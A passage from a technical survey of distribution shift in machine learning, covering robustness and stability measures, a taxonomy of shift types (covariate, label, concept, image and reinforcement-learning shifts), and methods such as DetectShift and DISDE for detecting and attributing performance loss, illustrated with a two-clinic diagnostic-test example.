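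The measure becomes informative again if only some variables can change. Namkoong and colleagues trained models on survey data from 2015 to predict whether low-income Americans had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. They allowed shifts only in the mix of ten core variables, including employment, health status and home visits by health professionals. For each person, they estimated the model's error rate given those variables and used it as the loss.

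| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability at an error threshold of 44% |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, had the lowest test error and the lowest stability score. Its performance dropped substantially on data from later years, while that of logistic regression and the random forest did not. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a lot over time. The measure was less successful with the other two models. It gave logistic regression a much higher score than the random forest, but they performed about equally well in later years.

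Gupta and Rothenhäusler use a restricted s-value to decide what data to collect. Suppose Boston knows how well a job programme worked in New York and wants to predict its effect locally. If the New York result is sensitive to the participants' ages, Boston should find out the ages of its own job seekers before it pays for less important data.

Both of these methods change how common certain people are. A hospital may instead want to know what would happen if its patients stayed the same but its doctors changed their habits. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, test this by dividing the variables into three groups:

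- Z, whose distribution stays fixed, such as the patients' age and disease status
- W, whose distribution given Z can change, such as whether a doctor orders a blood test
- V, the remaining variables, which keep the same relationship to W and Z

The joint distribution is P(V|W,Z) P(W|Z) P(Z), and only the middle factor changes. The method uses only W and Z to find the worst subsample of a chosen size, such as the 40% of patients on whom the model performs worst. It must take the same proportion from every group defined by Z, because otherwise the subsample might simply contain older patients. The age distribution changed substantially when Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the features of a diagnostic model shift together.

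The average loss on the subsample is also a worst-case risk. Its ambiguity set contains the permitted distributions that make no case more than 2.5 (1/0.4) times as common as it was. A smaller subsample allows larger shifts.

Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluated a sepsis model this way, using 10,000 held-out patients from one hospital. Doctors there ordered a particular test for 11% of patients. In the subsample of 39% of patients where the model performed worst, the ordering rate was 23%. A second hospital with similar patients also had a rate of 23%, and the model's accuracy there was close to the predicted worst case.

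This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the size of the subsample. A real shift also need not be the worst possible, so even a perfect method would often predict a lower accuracy than the model achieves at the next hospital.

The model was least accurate in subsamples where doctors ordered the test widely instead of mainly for patients with sepsis. A hospital could treat this as a warning of likely failure before adopting the model. But the method can only change how often recorded events occur. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

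### Reweighting and corruption together

To cover unseen inputs, a measure has to alter the cases themselves. In the measure that Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) propose in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, existing cases can become more or less common, as in the KL measure, and inputs can also be corrupted, for example by measurement error or deliberate tampering. They cite earlier studies in which models that withstood the first kind of change remained vulnerable to the second.

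Their method gives each change a cost. Suppose a case with input x becomes x′ and its weight goes from 1 to w. With the version of the method based on the KL divergence, the cost is:

θ₁ · w · ‖x′ − x‖² + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1)

The first term penalizes moving the input, and the second penalizes changing the weight. The outcome can't change, and the weights must still average 1. The model's stability is the lowest average penalty at which its weighted risk reaches the threshold. Setting θ₁ to infinity rules out corruption and gives the measures of Namkoong and colleagues and of Gupta and Rothenhäusler. Setting θ₂ to infinity allows only corruption.

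Suppose a model flags patients whose blood marker is above 10, and one healthy patient has a reading of 9.9. If an error raised the reading by 0.2, this patient would become a false positive. With θ₁ and θ₂ both equal to 1, the size of that change is 0.04, compared with 0.39 for doubling the weight of a patient whom the model already gets wrong. A model with many patients near the cut-off therefore looks fragile under this measure, while a measure based only on reweighting wouldn't detect the problem.

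This flexibility requires someone to choose θ₁ and θ₂, and there is no obvious way to weigh an error in a blood reading against a change in the number of patients. The cost also depends on the units. If the laboratory reported the marker in units one-tenth as large, the same error would be 2 instead of 0.2, and the cost would rise from 0.04 to 4. Blanchet and colleagues recommend varying the two parameters to see how a model responds to different mixtures of corruption and reweighting, which makes more sense than trusting one setting.

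### Comparisons with other models and with altered inputs

If labelled target data already exist, there is no need to imagine a worst case. But as the comparison of driving models showed, a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret when models start from different levels. Effective robustness adjusts for the starting level:

effective robustness = target accuracy − target accuracy expected from source accuracy

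Researchers estimate the expected value by fitting a curve to the source and target accuracies of many ordinary models. In the clinic example, suppose tests with 89% accuracy at the source typically score 80% at the new clinic, and tests with 97% typically score 90%. The original test scored 86% at the new clinic, so its effective robustness is +6 points. The second test, which missed more ill patients but never gave a false positive, scored 88%, so its effective robustness is −2 points.

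The second test is still more accurate at the new clinic, so effective robustness is less useful to a hospital choosing a test than to a researcher studying whether a training method helps with shifts in particular or just produces better models. The measure also depends on which ordinary models are used to set the expected accuracy, and it works only if source accuracy predicts target accuracy well, which isn't true of every shift.

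Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, object to using accuracy at all to measure stability, because it reflects how well a model performs its task, not how consistently it behaves. Their alternative, posterior agreement, compares the probabilities a model gives to each class before and after the input changes, for example when noise is added to a photograph.

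The overlap for each pair is the product of the two probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. A model that is 90% sure of "cat" both times has an overlap of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it switches to being 90% sure of "dog", the overlap falls to 0.18. If it is undecided both times, the overlap is 0.5. Posterior agreement averages the logarithms of these overlaps, after adjusting the model's overall confidence to maximize the agreement. The logarithm makes a confident reversal lower the score much more than a hesitant one.

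Posterior agreement requires no labels, which helps when outcomes take months to arrive. But like Tibo and colleagues' definition, it gives the best possible score to a classifier that gives the same confident answer for every input, so it needs to be used with a measure of accuracy.

### Why rankings change

Carvalho and colleagues found that the model most robust to one method of altering inputs was the least robust to another. Simple models can show such reversals too. The ranking of the two clinic tests reverses several times, depending on the measure and the permitted shift. If a fraction p of patients are ill, the original test's error rate is 0.1 + 0.1p and the second test's is 0.3p.

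| Measure | Original test | Second test | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate, with up to 40% of patients ill | 14% | 12% | Second |
| Highest error rate, with up to 70% of patients ill | 17% | 21% | Original |
| Divergence needed for 14% error, if only the disease rate changes | 0.31 | 0.44 | Second |
| Divergence needed for 18% error, if only the disease rate changes | 1.36 | 0.75 | Original |
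| Divergence needed for 18% error, if anything can be reweighted | 0.02 | 0.18 | Second |

The first four rows give different rankings because the error rates cross when half the patients are ill. The second test has the lower error rate below that point because it has no false positives, and the higher one above it because it misses more ill patients. In the last row, the shift can also make each test's mistakes more common among the ill and the healthy. The ranking then depends on the source error rate, which is lower for the second test.

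Like the ranking, the size of a stability score depends on which changes are allowed. With a threshold of 18%, the original test has a stability of 1.36 if only the disease rate can change and 0.02 if anything can change.

Averaging several robustness measures into a single score requires someone to choose the weights. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* for developers who want a model to be accurate, fast and robust. They point out that it is often unclear how to trade one goal against another before seeing the available models. They prefer to discard a model only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and to let experts choose among the rest.

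For the two tests, the most useful result is a graph of error against disease rate. The lines cross where half the patients are ill, so a clinic should choose the second test if it expects a lower rate and the original if it expects a higher one. A single score would not show where the lines cross. By contrast, when Namkoong and colleagues repeated their comparison of the doctor-visit models for error thresholds from 28% to 50%, LightGBM remained the least stable throughout. For shifts in those ten variables, a single score would have been enough warning about LightGBM.

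## Kinds of distribution shift

A model's stability depends heavily on which changes are allowed. Most of the names researchers use for common changes come from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution.

### Four changes from two factorisations

If the input comes first, the factors are P(X) and P(Y|X). If the outcome comes first, they are P(Y) and P(X|Y). Each factor can change:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). For example, an economic trend may change how much people earn without changing the risk of default at each income.
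- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. A customer of a recommendation service may develop new interests while everything the service has recorded about that customer stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease may be more common in one region than another, yet cause the same symptoms in both.
- Change in P(X|Y): the same outcome produces different inputs, as when new variants of COVID-19 caused a loss of smell less often. This type has no settled name.

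A covariate shift doesn't change the best prediction for any input, but it can still raise a model's error rate. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. The outcome is nearly certain when the measurement is far from zero, but at zero both outcomes are equally likely. Measurements cluster around −2 and 2 in the source, and around −1 and 1 in the target. Values near zero are about 20 times as common in the target, so even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes there. An imperfect model may make additional mistakes because it may have learned the relationship well only where the source had many cases.

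The types are easy to confuse. Moreno-Torres and colleagues offer another example as a covariate shift, but it shows a change in P(X|Y). Each of two classes has its own cluster of measurements, centred at −1.5 and 1.5 in the source and at −1.5 and 0.5 in the target. The researchers say that P(Y|X) stays the same and that the best dividing line between the classes moves, but these can't both be true. A measurement of 0 is halfway between the clusters in the source and closer to the second cluster in the target, so it becomes more likely to belong to the second class.

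### Where the names came from

Moreno-Torres and colleagues took the term "dataset shift" from a 2009 book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In its opening chapter, Amos Storkey distinguished six cases, including covariate shift, "prior probability shift" (which many researchers now call label shift), and sample selection bias, where some members of a population are more likely than others to end up in the data.

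Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat selection bias as a cause of distribution shift rather than a type of it. This seems right, because selection bias can produce several types. If a company collects fewer examples of one class to save money, the class frequencies in its data differ from those in deployment, which is a label shift. If social scientists mostly survey students at their own university, the mix of inputs differs instead.

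A 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that researchers used the names for kinds of distribution shift inconsistently. Several papers defined covariate shift as a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed, while another defined it as a change in P(Y|X). Some papers also used "concept drift" for any dataset shift.

The review didn't end the confusion over "concept shift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term for a change in P(Y|X) when the inputs cause the outcome, and for a change in P(X|Y) when the outcome causes the inputs. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that the term originally meant a change in P(Y|X) and that researchers later extended it to other conditional distributions. The original meaning is more useful for judging a model that predicts Y from X, because P(Y|X) is the relationship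 the model has learned.

Researchers also disagree about how often several things change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both factors were rare and considered them "impossible to solve". Barrainkua and colleagues write that most real shifts are compound, meaning that the distributions of several variables change at once. Two hospitals, for example, would rarely differ only in their disease rates.

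### One event with two names

At the two clinics, only the disease rate changes, yet the chance of disease after a positive test rises from 47% to 84%. Odds show why. A positive result is eight times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of disease by eight:

- At the source clinic, the odds are 1 to 9 before the test and 8 to 9 after a positive result, which is a 47% chance.
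- At the new clinic, the odds are 2 to 3 before the test and 16 to 3 after a positive result, which is an 84% chance.

The odds of disease before the test are six times as high at the new clinic, so the odds after any given result are too. The probability of disease would be the same at both clinics only after a result that proved it or ruled it out.

This event is a label shift when described outcome first, but a concept shift when described input first, because P(Y|X) has changed. P(X) has changed as well, so by the strict definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the input-first description puts this simple event among the shifts they considered impossible to solve.

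The reverse can happen too. Suppose the share of positive tests rose from 17% to 38%, as it does between the two clinics, but a positive result still meant a 47% chance of disease and a negative one a 2% chance. This would be a covariate shift. Described with the outcome first, however, the same shift changes all three figures: the disease rate rises from 10% to 19%, the share of cases detected from 80% to 92%, and the false positive rate from 10% to 25%. The population and the laboratory would have to change together, by exactly the amounts that keep the meaning of each result the same, which is possible but unlikely.

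### Shifts as changed mechanisms

This coincidence suggests a way to choose between descriptions. A mechanism is the process that generates one variable from its direct causes. Subbaswamy and colleagues define a mechanism shift as any change in the distribution of a variable given its direct causes. They draw the variables as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The clinic graph has one arrow, from disease to test result. Its two mechanisms are whatever makes people ill and the way the test responds to illness.

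The move to the new clinic changes only the mechanism that makes people ill. The chance of disease after a positive test changes as a consequence, but it isn't a mechanism, since a positive result doesn't make anyone ill. Label shift is therefore a more useful description here than concept shift, because it identifies the mechanism that changed.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues build causal direction into their definitions. They allow covariate shift only where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift only where the outcome causes the inputs. But many models use both causes and effects as inputs. Suppose the disease spreads by contact, and at both clinics 55% of exposed patients and 5% of the others are ill. If 10% of patients at the source clinic and 70% at the new one were exposed, the disease rates are 10% and 40%, as before. The type of shift now depends on the model's inputs:

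- For a model that receives only the test result, this is still a label shift.
- For a model that receives the test result and the exposure, it is a covariate shift. After a positive test, the chance of disease is 91% for exposed patients and 30% for the others, at both clinics. Only the mix of patients differs. It isn't a label shift for this model, because 55% of the ill had been exposed at the source clinic and 96% at the new one.

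The only thing that changed was how many people were exposed. The mechanism that changed is therefore the same for every model, but the name of the shift depends partly on what the model measures.

Some mechanism shifts are narrower than others. If a laboratory machine starts to read two units too high, only the average reading changes. In other cases, one of a variable's causes becomes stronger or weaker while the others act as before. Subbaswamy and colleagues treat both as special cases of mechanism shift and mark the affected arrows in the graph as unstable.

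The causal view works best when someone already knows the graph, and even then the data may not show exactly what happened. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes a fair coin that comes up heads 75% of the time after somebody alters it. The alteration could turn half of the tails into heads, or it could turn all tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both produce the same distribution.

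Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, face a similar problem with data that have no separate outcome variable, so the four types don't apply. They describe a shift as a rule that moves each source point to a new position, but many rules can produce the same target distribution. A drop in monthly sales, for instance, could reflect a temporary supply problem or a lasting change in what customers want. Tests can rule out some explanations, but often not all.

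### What the factorisations leave out

The exposure example also shows that an unmeasured variable can make a stable relationship seem to change. If nobody records exposure, the meaning of a positive test seems to change, although it has not changed among exposed patients or among unexposed ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a similar risk with chest X-rays, where both image style and the chance of pneumonia can vary with the hospital department. If nobody records the department, a model can learn a link between style and pneumonia that a new imaging protocol would break. A model that also takes the department as an input could use a relationship that the new protocol would not change.

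Another of their examples is a model that used one hospital's records to predict whether patients would die within three years. For 68% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. That timing depends on hospital rules and doctors' preferences, which vary from place to place even when the patients are alike.

Barrainkua and colleagues use the term demographic shift for changes in the proportions of groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for men and 75% accurate for women. If the share of women rises from 20% to 60%, overall accuracy falls from 91% to 83%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. If sex is one of the inputs, this can also count as a covariate shift, but the separate name emphasizes which groups the errors affect. Barrainkua and colleagues warn that a model that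 treats groups fairly at one hospital may not do so at another that serves a different community.

Covariate shift is also a broad category. It includes a change in a clinic's share of exposed patients from 10% to 70%, and it can include an adult clinic starting to admit children. Overlap holds in the first case but fails in the second, where only medical knowledge can support the assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same for children.

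The factorisations also don't include time. They compare one source with one target, whether the change between them was sudden or gradual. Suppose the disease rate rises steadily from 10% to 40% over 30 months. The classifier that flags nobody would average 75% accuracy over that period. If the rate jumped to 40% on the first day, it would average 60%, even though the starting and final distributions are the same in both cases.

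Finally, the factorisations don't show why a change happened. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* mentions spam filters, which may miss spam that looks different from the spam used to develop them. If spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, P(X|Y) changes, just as it would if fashions in advertising changed. But spammers, unlike fashions, can also respond to the next filter.

A model's decisions can also affect the data used to train later models. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of a lender that never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so those applicants are missing from the training data for its next credit-scoring model. If the lender decided using only recorded inputs, the relationship between those inputs and repayment is the same among accepted applicants as among all applicants, but some kinds of applicant never appear in the data.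 If loan officers also relied on impressions they didn't write down, that relationship may differ between the two groups.

### Labels from image research

Researchers who work with images often describe shifts by visible attributes such as colour or background. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, use three labels from earlier work by Wiles and colleagues. Their simplest example is a set of drawings in which a model has to recognise squares, ellipses and hearts. In the target data, every combination of shape and colour is equally common. The source data can differ from this in three ways:

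- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes together with the label in the source but not in the target. For example, every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue.
- Low-data drift: some attribute values are much rarer in the source than in the target. For example, there are only a few red drawings.
- Unseen-data shift: some attribute values occur only in the target. For example, the source contains no blue drawings.

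These labels do not correspond one-to-one with the standard types. A red square is a square in both datasets, so this kind of spurious correlation leaves P(Y|X) unchanged for every drawing that occurs in both. The mix of drawings differs, because the source has no blue squares. But a model that relied only on colour would be right every time in the source and a third of the time in the target, which is a severe concept shift for the one feature it uses. The metal tokens in the pneumonia X-rays worked in much the same way.

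Real datasets often combine several of these problems. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the target images come from cameras in new places (an unseen-data shift), and some animals appear far less often than others (a low-data drift). Jeon and colleagues found that combined shifts usually reduced accuracy more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it accounted for most of the difficulty.

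### Systems that generate their own data

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its actions affect what it encounters next, whereas the classifier in the clinic example doesn't affect which patients it sees. An agent's data can therefore change a great deal even when its environment stays the same.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, factor a single step of this process. The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the environment then moves to a new state s′ and produces a reward r:

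p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′)

The five factors correspond to five components that can change: the state in which the agent starts, the way it observes that state, the way its decisions turn into actions, the way the environment responds, and the way it earns rewards. (After the first step, p(s) is just the result of earlier steps.)

Wibowo and colleagues count a difference in the data as a shift only if one of these components has changed. If an agent learns to reach a new part of a maze, its observations change, but no shift has occurred. There is also no shift if obstacles move one cell at every step under a fixed rule, but there is one if they start to move two cells. Many earlier definitions compare the data directly, so they would count the gap between records of an old strategy and the situations that a new strategy leads to as a shift. Wibowo and colleagues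 regard that gap as a lack of data.

The rule from Wibowo and colleagues can differ from the usual definition of shift when a model influences people. If patients avoid a hospital because of its model, the distribution of patients changes, which the usual definition counts as a shift. Under their rule, it wouldn't count if patients had always been disposed to react to such a model this way. The usual definition is better for a hospital that wants to know whether its model's accuracy will drop, while theirs is better for finding out what has changed in the world.

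They also separate what changes from when it changes. A component may differ between training and use, change while the agent is still learning, or do both. This restores some of the information about timing that the standard types leave out.

As with the coin, different changes can look alike. Suppose an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its new camera mirrors the image. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases, although two components have changed. It could discover the problem only by moving and noticing that the image moves the wrong way.

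A method that copes with a change in one component may fail when another component changes. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from a robot-control benchmark. When the scene's colours changed substantially, the method PIE-G lost 30% of its original success rate and another method, SGQN, lost 64%. When the camera's position and angle changed substantially, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN lost 43%. These percentages are approximate because the original success rates come from published graphs.

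In their own experiment, three learning algorithms had to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 attempts, the researchers changed one component and let learning continue for another 150. One algorithm, DQN, recovered best when the obstacles began to move, but this was the most harmful change for another, PPO. The experiment used only five runs per condition in a very simple world, so it is more a demonstration than a guide to choosing an algorithm.

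In this taxonomy too, as at the clinics, the type of shift depends partly on which variables the analyst chooses. Wibowo and colleagues treat the colour of a table as part of the state, so a new colour is a change in the starting state. Someone who defined the state as the positions of objects would call it a change in how the agent observes the state.

The table lists the types in their simplest form. The examples for the reinforcement-learning components are the changes Wibowo and colleagues made on the grid.

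| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | | | |
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The chance of each outcome given the input | More patients have been exposed, and the model's inputs include exposure |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is | The inputs that each outcome produces | A disease becomes more common, and the test works as before |
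| Concept shift | The chance of each outcome given the input | The mix of inputs, under strict definitions | A customer's interests change but their recorded details don't |
| Change in inputs given the outcome | The inputs that each outcome produces | How common each outcome is, under strict definitions | Spammers reword their messages |
| Demographic shift | The proportions of groups | The distribution within each group | The share of women rises from 20% to 60% |
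| **Images** | | | |
| Spurious correlation | The link between an attribute and the label | How common each attribute value and label is | Squares are always red in the source only |
| Low-data drift | How common some attribute values are | Which values occur | Red drawings are rare in the source |
| Unseen-data shift | Which attribute values occur | The meaning of the labels | Blue drawings occur only in the target |
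| **Reinforcement learning** | | | |
| Starting state | Where the agent begins | The other four components | The agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom |
| Observation | What the agent observes in a given state | The other four components | The agent's view of nearby cells is off by one cell in each direction |
| Policy implementation | How the agent's calculations become actions | The other four components | The program rounds the numbers it uses to choose an action |
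| Environment's response | What follows from an action | The other four components | Obstacles that stood still begin to move |
| Reward | What the agent earns | The other four components | The penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1, the reward for reaching the goal falls from 10 to 1, and each move costs more |

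## Finding out what has changed

When a hospital notices that its model has become less accurate, it usually doesn't know which type of shift is responsible. Before choosing a remedy, it has three tasks:

- Detection: find out whether the data have changed.
- Identification: find out which part of the distribution has changed.
- Attribution: work out how much of the lost performance each change explains.

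A method that does one of these well may not help much with the others. For example, a new billing system could alter half the columns in a hospital's records without affecting any predictions, while a small fault in one laboratory machine caused most of the new errors. Babbar, Guo and Rudin argue in *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2025) that people can't make good decisions if they know only that a change occurred, or only its size. They would rather tell a user what changed, such as that the new dataset has fewer examples of a certain kind.

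### Detecting a change

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. It measures the difference between the samples, then pools them and repeatedly splits the cases into two groups at random to see how large a difference chance alone produces. If the observed difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the test reports a change.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how much the distribution of a single variable differs between source and target data. If 60% of source patients and 45% of target patients are under 50, and the gap is no larger at any other age, the test statistic is 0.15. Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how the variables combine. For example, at each of two clinics, half the patients might have a fever and half might have a cough. If the same patients have both symptoms at one clinic and nobody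 has both at the other, single-variable tests will find no difference. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it compares averages of many functions of all the variables together.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared such tests on artificial changes inserted into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. When the changes were strong, a fast version of MMD detected 80.4% of them and raised false alarms 3.2% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm every time, even when nothing had been changed, because some columns resembled ID numbers and differed between the samples anyway. When the researchers altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes, even MMD was unreliable.

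A test can correctly detect a change that has little effect on the model. With a million patients at each clinic, a test would detect a rise in positive results from 17.0% to 17.2%, which would harm hardly any model. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports several tasks in which half the input variables had changed significantly. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points on one of these tasks and by 11.9 on another, so the number of changed variables was a poor guide to the effect on the model.

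Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, warn that people who get alarms about negligible shifts learn to ignore alarms. They also note that a model that predicts hospital readmissions might be 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, and that this small overall drop could hide a large one for a particular group of patients. Their method therefore requires an expert to set in advance the smallest group and the smallest drop in performance worth reporting. It then tests whether any group of at least that size has had a larger drop, separately for changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y|X).

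### Testing each part of the distribution

To choose a remedy, a hospital needs to know which factor of the distribution has changed. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) presents DetectShift, which tests for a change in the joint distribution and in each of P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). DetectShift measures all five changes with the KL divergence of the target from the source, so their sizes are comparable.

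The method pools the source and target data and trains a classifier to predict which dataset each case came from. If the classifier gives a case three-to-one odds of coming from the target, and the datasets are equally large, such cases are about three times as common in the target. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over target cases gives an estimate of the divergence. The classifier can use X, Y or both, which yields three of the five divergences. The other two follow by subtraction, since

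KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

The joint distributions of the two clinics diverge by 0.31. If we factor the joint distribution as P(Y)P(X|Y), all 0.31 comes from the disease rate and none from the test's behaviour. If we factor it as P(X)P(Y|X), 0.12 comes from the mix of test results and 0.19 from the probability of disease given each result. A label shift therefore also appears as a change in P(X) and P(Y|X), and the useful evidence for it is that P(X|Y) has not changed.

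Maia Polo and colleagues confirmed this pattern with two image datasets and a set of product reviews. They changed only how common each class was, and DetectShift found a change in everything except P(X|Y).

Samples from identical distributions still differ slightly, so each divergence needs its own test. To test P(X|Y), DetectShift shuffles the labels that mark cases as source or target, but only among cases with the same outcome. To test P(Y|X), it replaces the target outcomes with random ones from a model of Y given X. The false alarm rate is less certain for P(Y|X) because it depends on how good that model is.

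In one experiment, the source data were handwritten digits from MNIST, and the target data included a growing share of digits from another set, USPS. Maia Polo and colleagues found changes in P(X) and P(X|Y) but no clear change in P(Y) or P(Y|X). This makes sense, because the way people write a 7 may differ between the sets, while the correct label for a given image stays the same. The result suggested reweighting the source images, which did improve predictions. But each target test set had only about 300 images, so the tests could easily have missed a real change in P(Y) or P(Y|X).

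Tracking the sizes over time can also be useful. In monthly credit records from Brazil, the mix of borrowers drifted steadily from August 2019. From February 2020, when the outcomes began to cover the pandemic, changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up a larger share of the total. The researchers speculate that banks' relief measures, such as longer payment periods, were the reason.

### Attributing the lost performance

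A large divergence between training and target data may affect only cases that the model handles easily. DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) measures the shift's effect on performance rather than its size. Cai and colleagues designed it for people who have enough labelled target data to evaluate a model but not to train a new one.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x in the source, and R_Q(x) its average loss on cases with the same input in the target. If R_P and R_Q differ, the relationship between X and Y has changed in a way that affects the model. Since this comparison needs inputs that occur in both places, DISDE defines a shared distribution S, in which an input is common only if it is common in both the source and the target:

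s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p, q and s are the frequencies of an input in the source, the target and the shared distribution. S isn't a real population, so DISDE approximates it by reweighting real cases:

1. Train a domain classifier to predict from X alone whether a case came from the source or the target, assuming equal numbers of each.
2. Weight each source case by its predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target case by its predicted probability of coming from the source.
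3. Calculate the model's average loss on the source cases, the reweighted source cases, the reweighted target cases and the target cases.
4. Take the difference between each average and the next.

The three differences add up to the whole loss of performance:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

In the clinic example, a patient with a positive test has a 69% chance of coming from the new clinic, compared with 43% for a patient with a negative test. After reweighting, 25% of patients test positive, compared with 17% at the source and 38% at the new clinic. For the classifier that flags nobody, the four error rates are 10%, 13.5%, 30.6% and 40%.

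| Part of the loss | What changes | Points lost at the clinic | Remedy Cai and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | The mix of inputs, from source to shared | 3.5 | Reweight the source data |
| E_S[R_Q − R_P] | The relationship between X and Y | 17.1 | Collect labelled target data or add new inputs |
| E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | The mix of inputs, from shared to target | 9.4 | Collect labelled examples of the inputs that were rare in the source |

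DISDE attributes more than half of the loss to the relationship between X and Y, although only the disease rate changed. The arithmetic is correct, but the remedy it suggests takes much more work than looking up the new disease rate. Cai and colleagues point out that the analyst can replace X with other variables, including Y. With Y, the middle term here is zero and the change in disease rate accounts for all 30 points.

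Even with X, the loss can be divided in other ways. Singh and colleagues start from a simpler division that changes the inputs first and then the relationship, without a shared distribution. For the clinic, this order assigns 9.4 points to the inputs and 20.6 to the relationship, while the reverse order would assign 15 to each. The total is 30 points either way, but its division is partly a convention, so a hospital shouldn't base its spending on small differences between the terms.

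### Testing DISDE on known shifts

Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on shifts whose cause they already knew. In their main case, a model was trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland.

The other cases in the table use different data. In two of them, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easier to predict because most are still in school. The last two involve models that classify land use from satellite images.

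| Case | Input mix, source to shared | Relationship | Input mix, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25 in the training data | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 in the training data | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

For Maryland, DISDE correctly assigned most of the accuracy loss to a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome, and the standard error of that term was only about one percentage point. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. However, DISDE didn't identify education as the missing variable, so an analyst would have had to think of it.

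For the model trained only on young people, nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from people unlike those in the training data. New data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were scarce in the training data rather than absent, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%.

This last result does not fit the table of remedies perfectly. The largest term was still the one that suggests collecting new data, but Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the first term was larger than it had been in the extreme case and because the data included people of every age. They acknowledge that the split between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it makes sense to add the two terms together and then check separately whether the source has enough cases to reweight.

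The satellite case shows why a remedy can fail. The training images were taken before 2013, while the target images were taken in 2016 or later and covered a different mix of regions. Domain Adversarial Neural Network (DANN) training uses unlabelled target images to learn features whose distribution looks the same in both datasets, but it was no more accurate on the target images than standard training.

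Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the features each network had learned instead of to the raw images. DANN had reduced the loss from the mix of features from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But the loss from the relationship between features and land use rose from zero to 5.3 points, possibly because the two datasets should look different. If the target really contains more farmland, a network can make the distributions match only by giving some farmland the features of something else.

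### Finding the features responsible

A hospital that learns that P(Y|X) has changed still has to find out where. One could fit a model to the source and another to the target, then compare them, but a model fitted to a few target cases may be so noisy that almost every feature seems to have changed. SGShift, which Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) describe in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keeps the source model and learns only a correction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest version is

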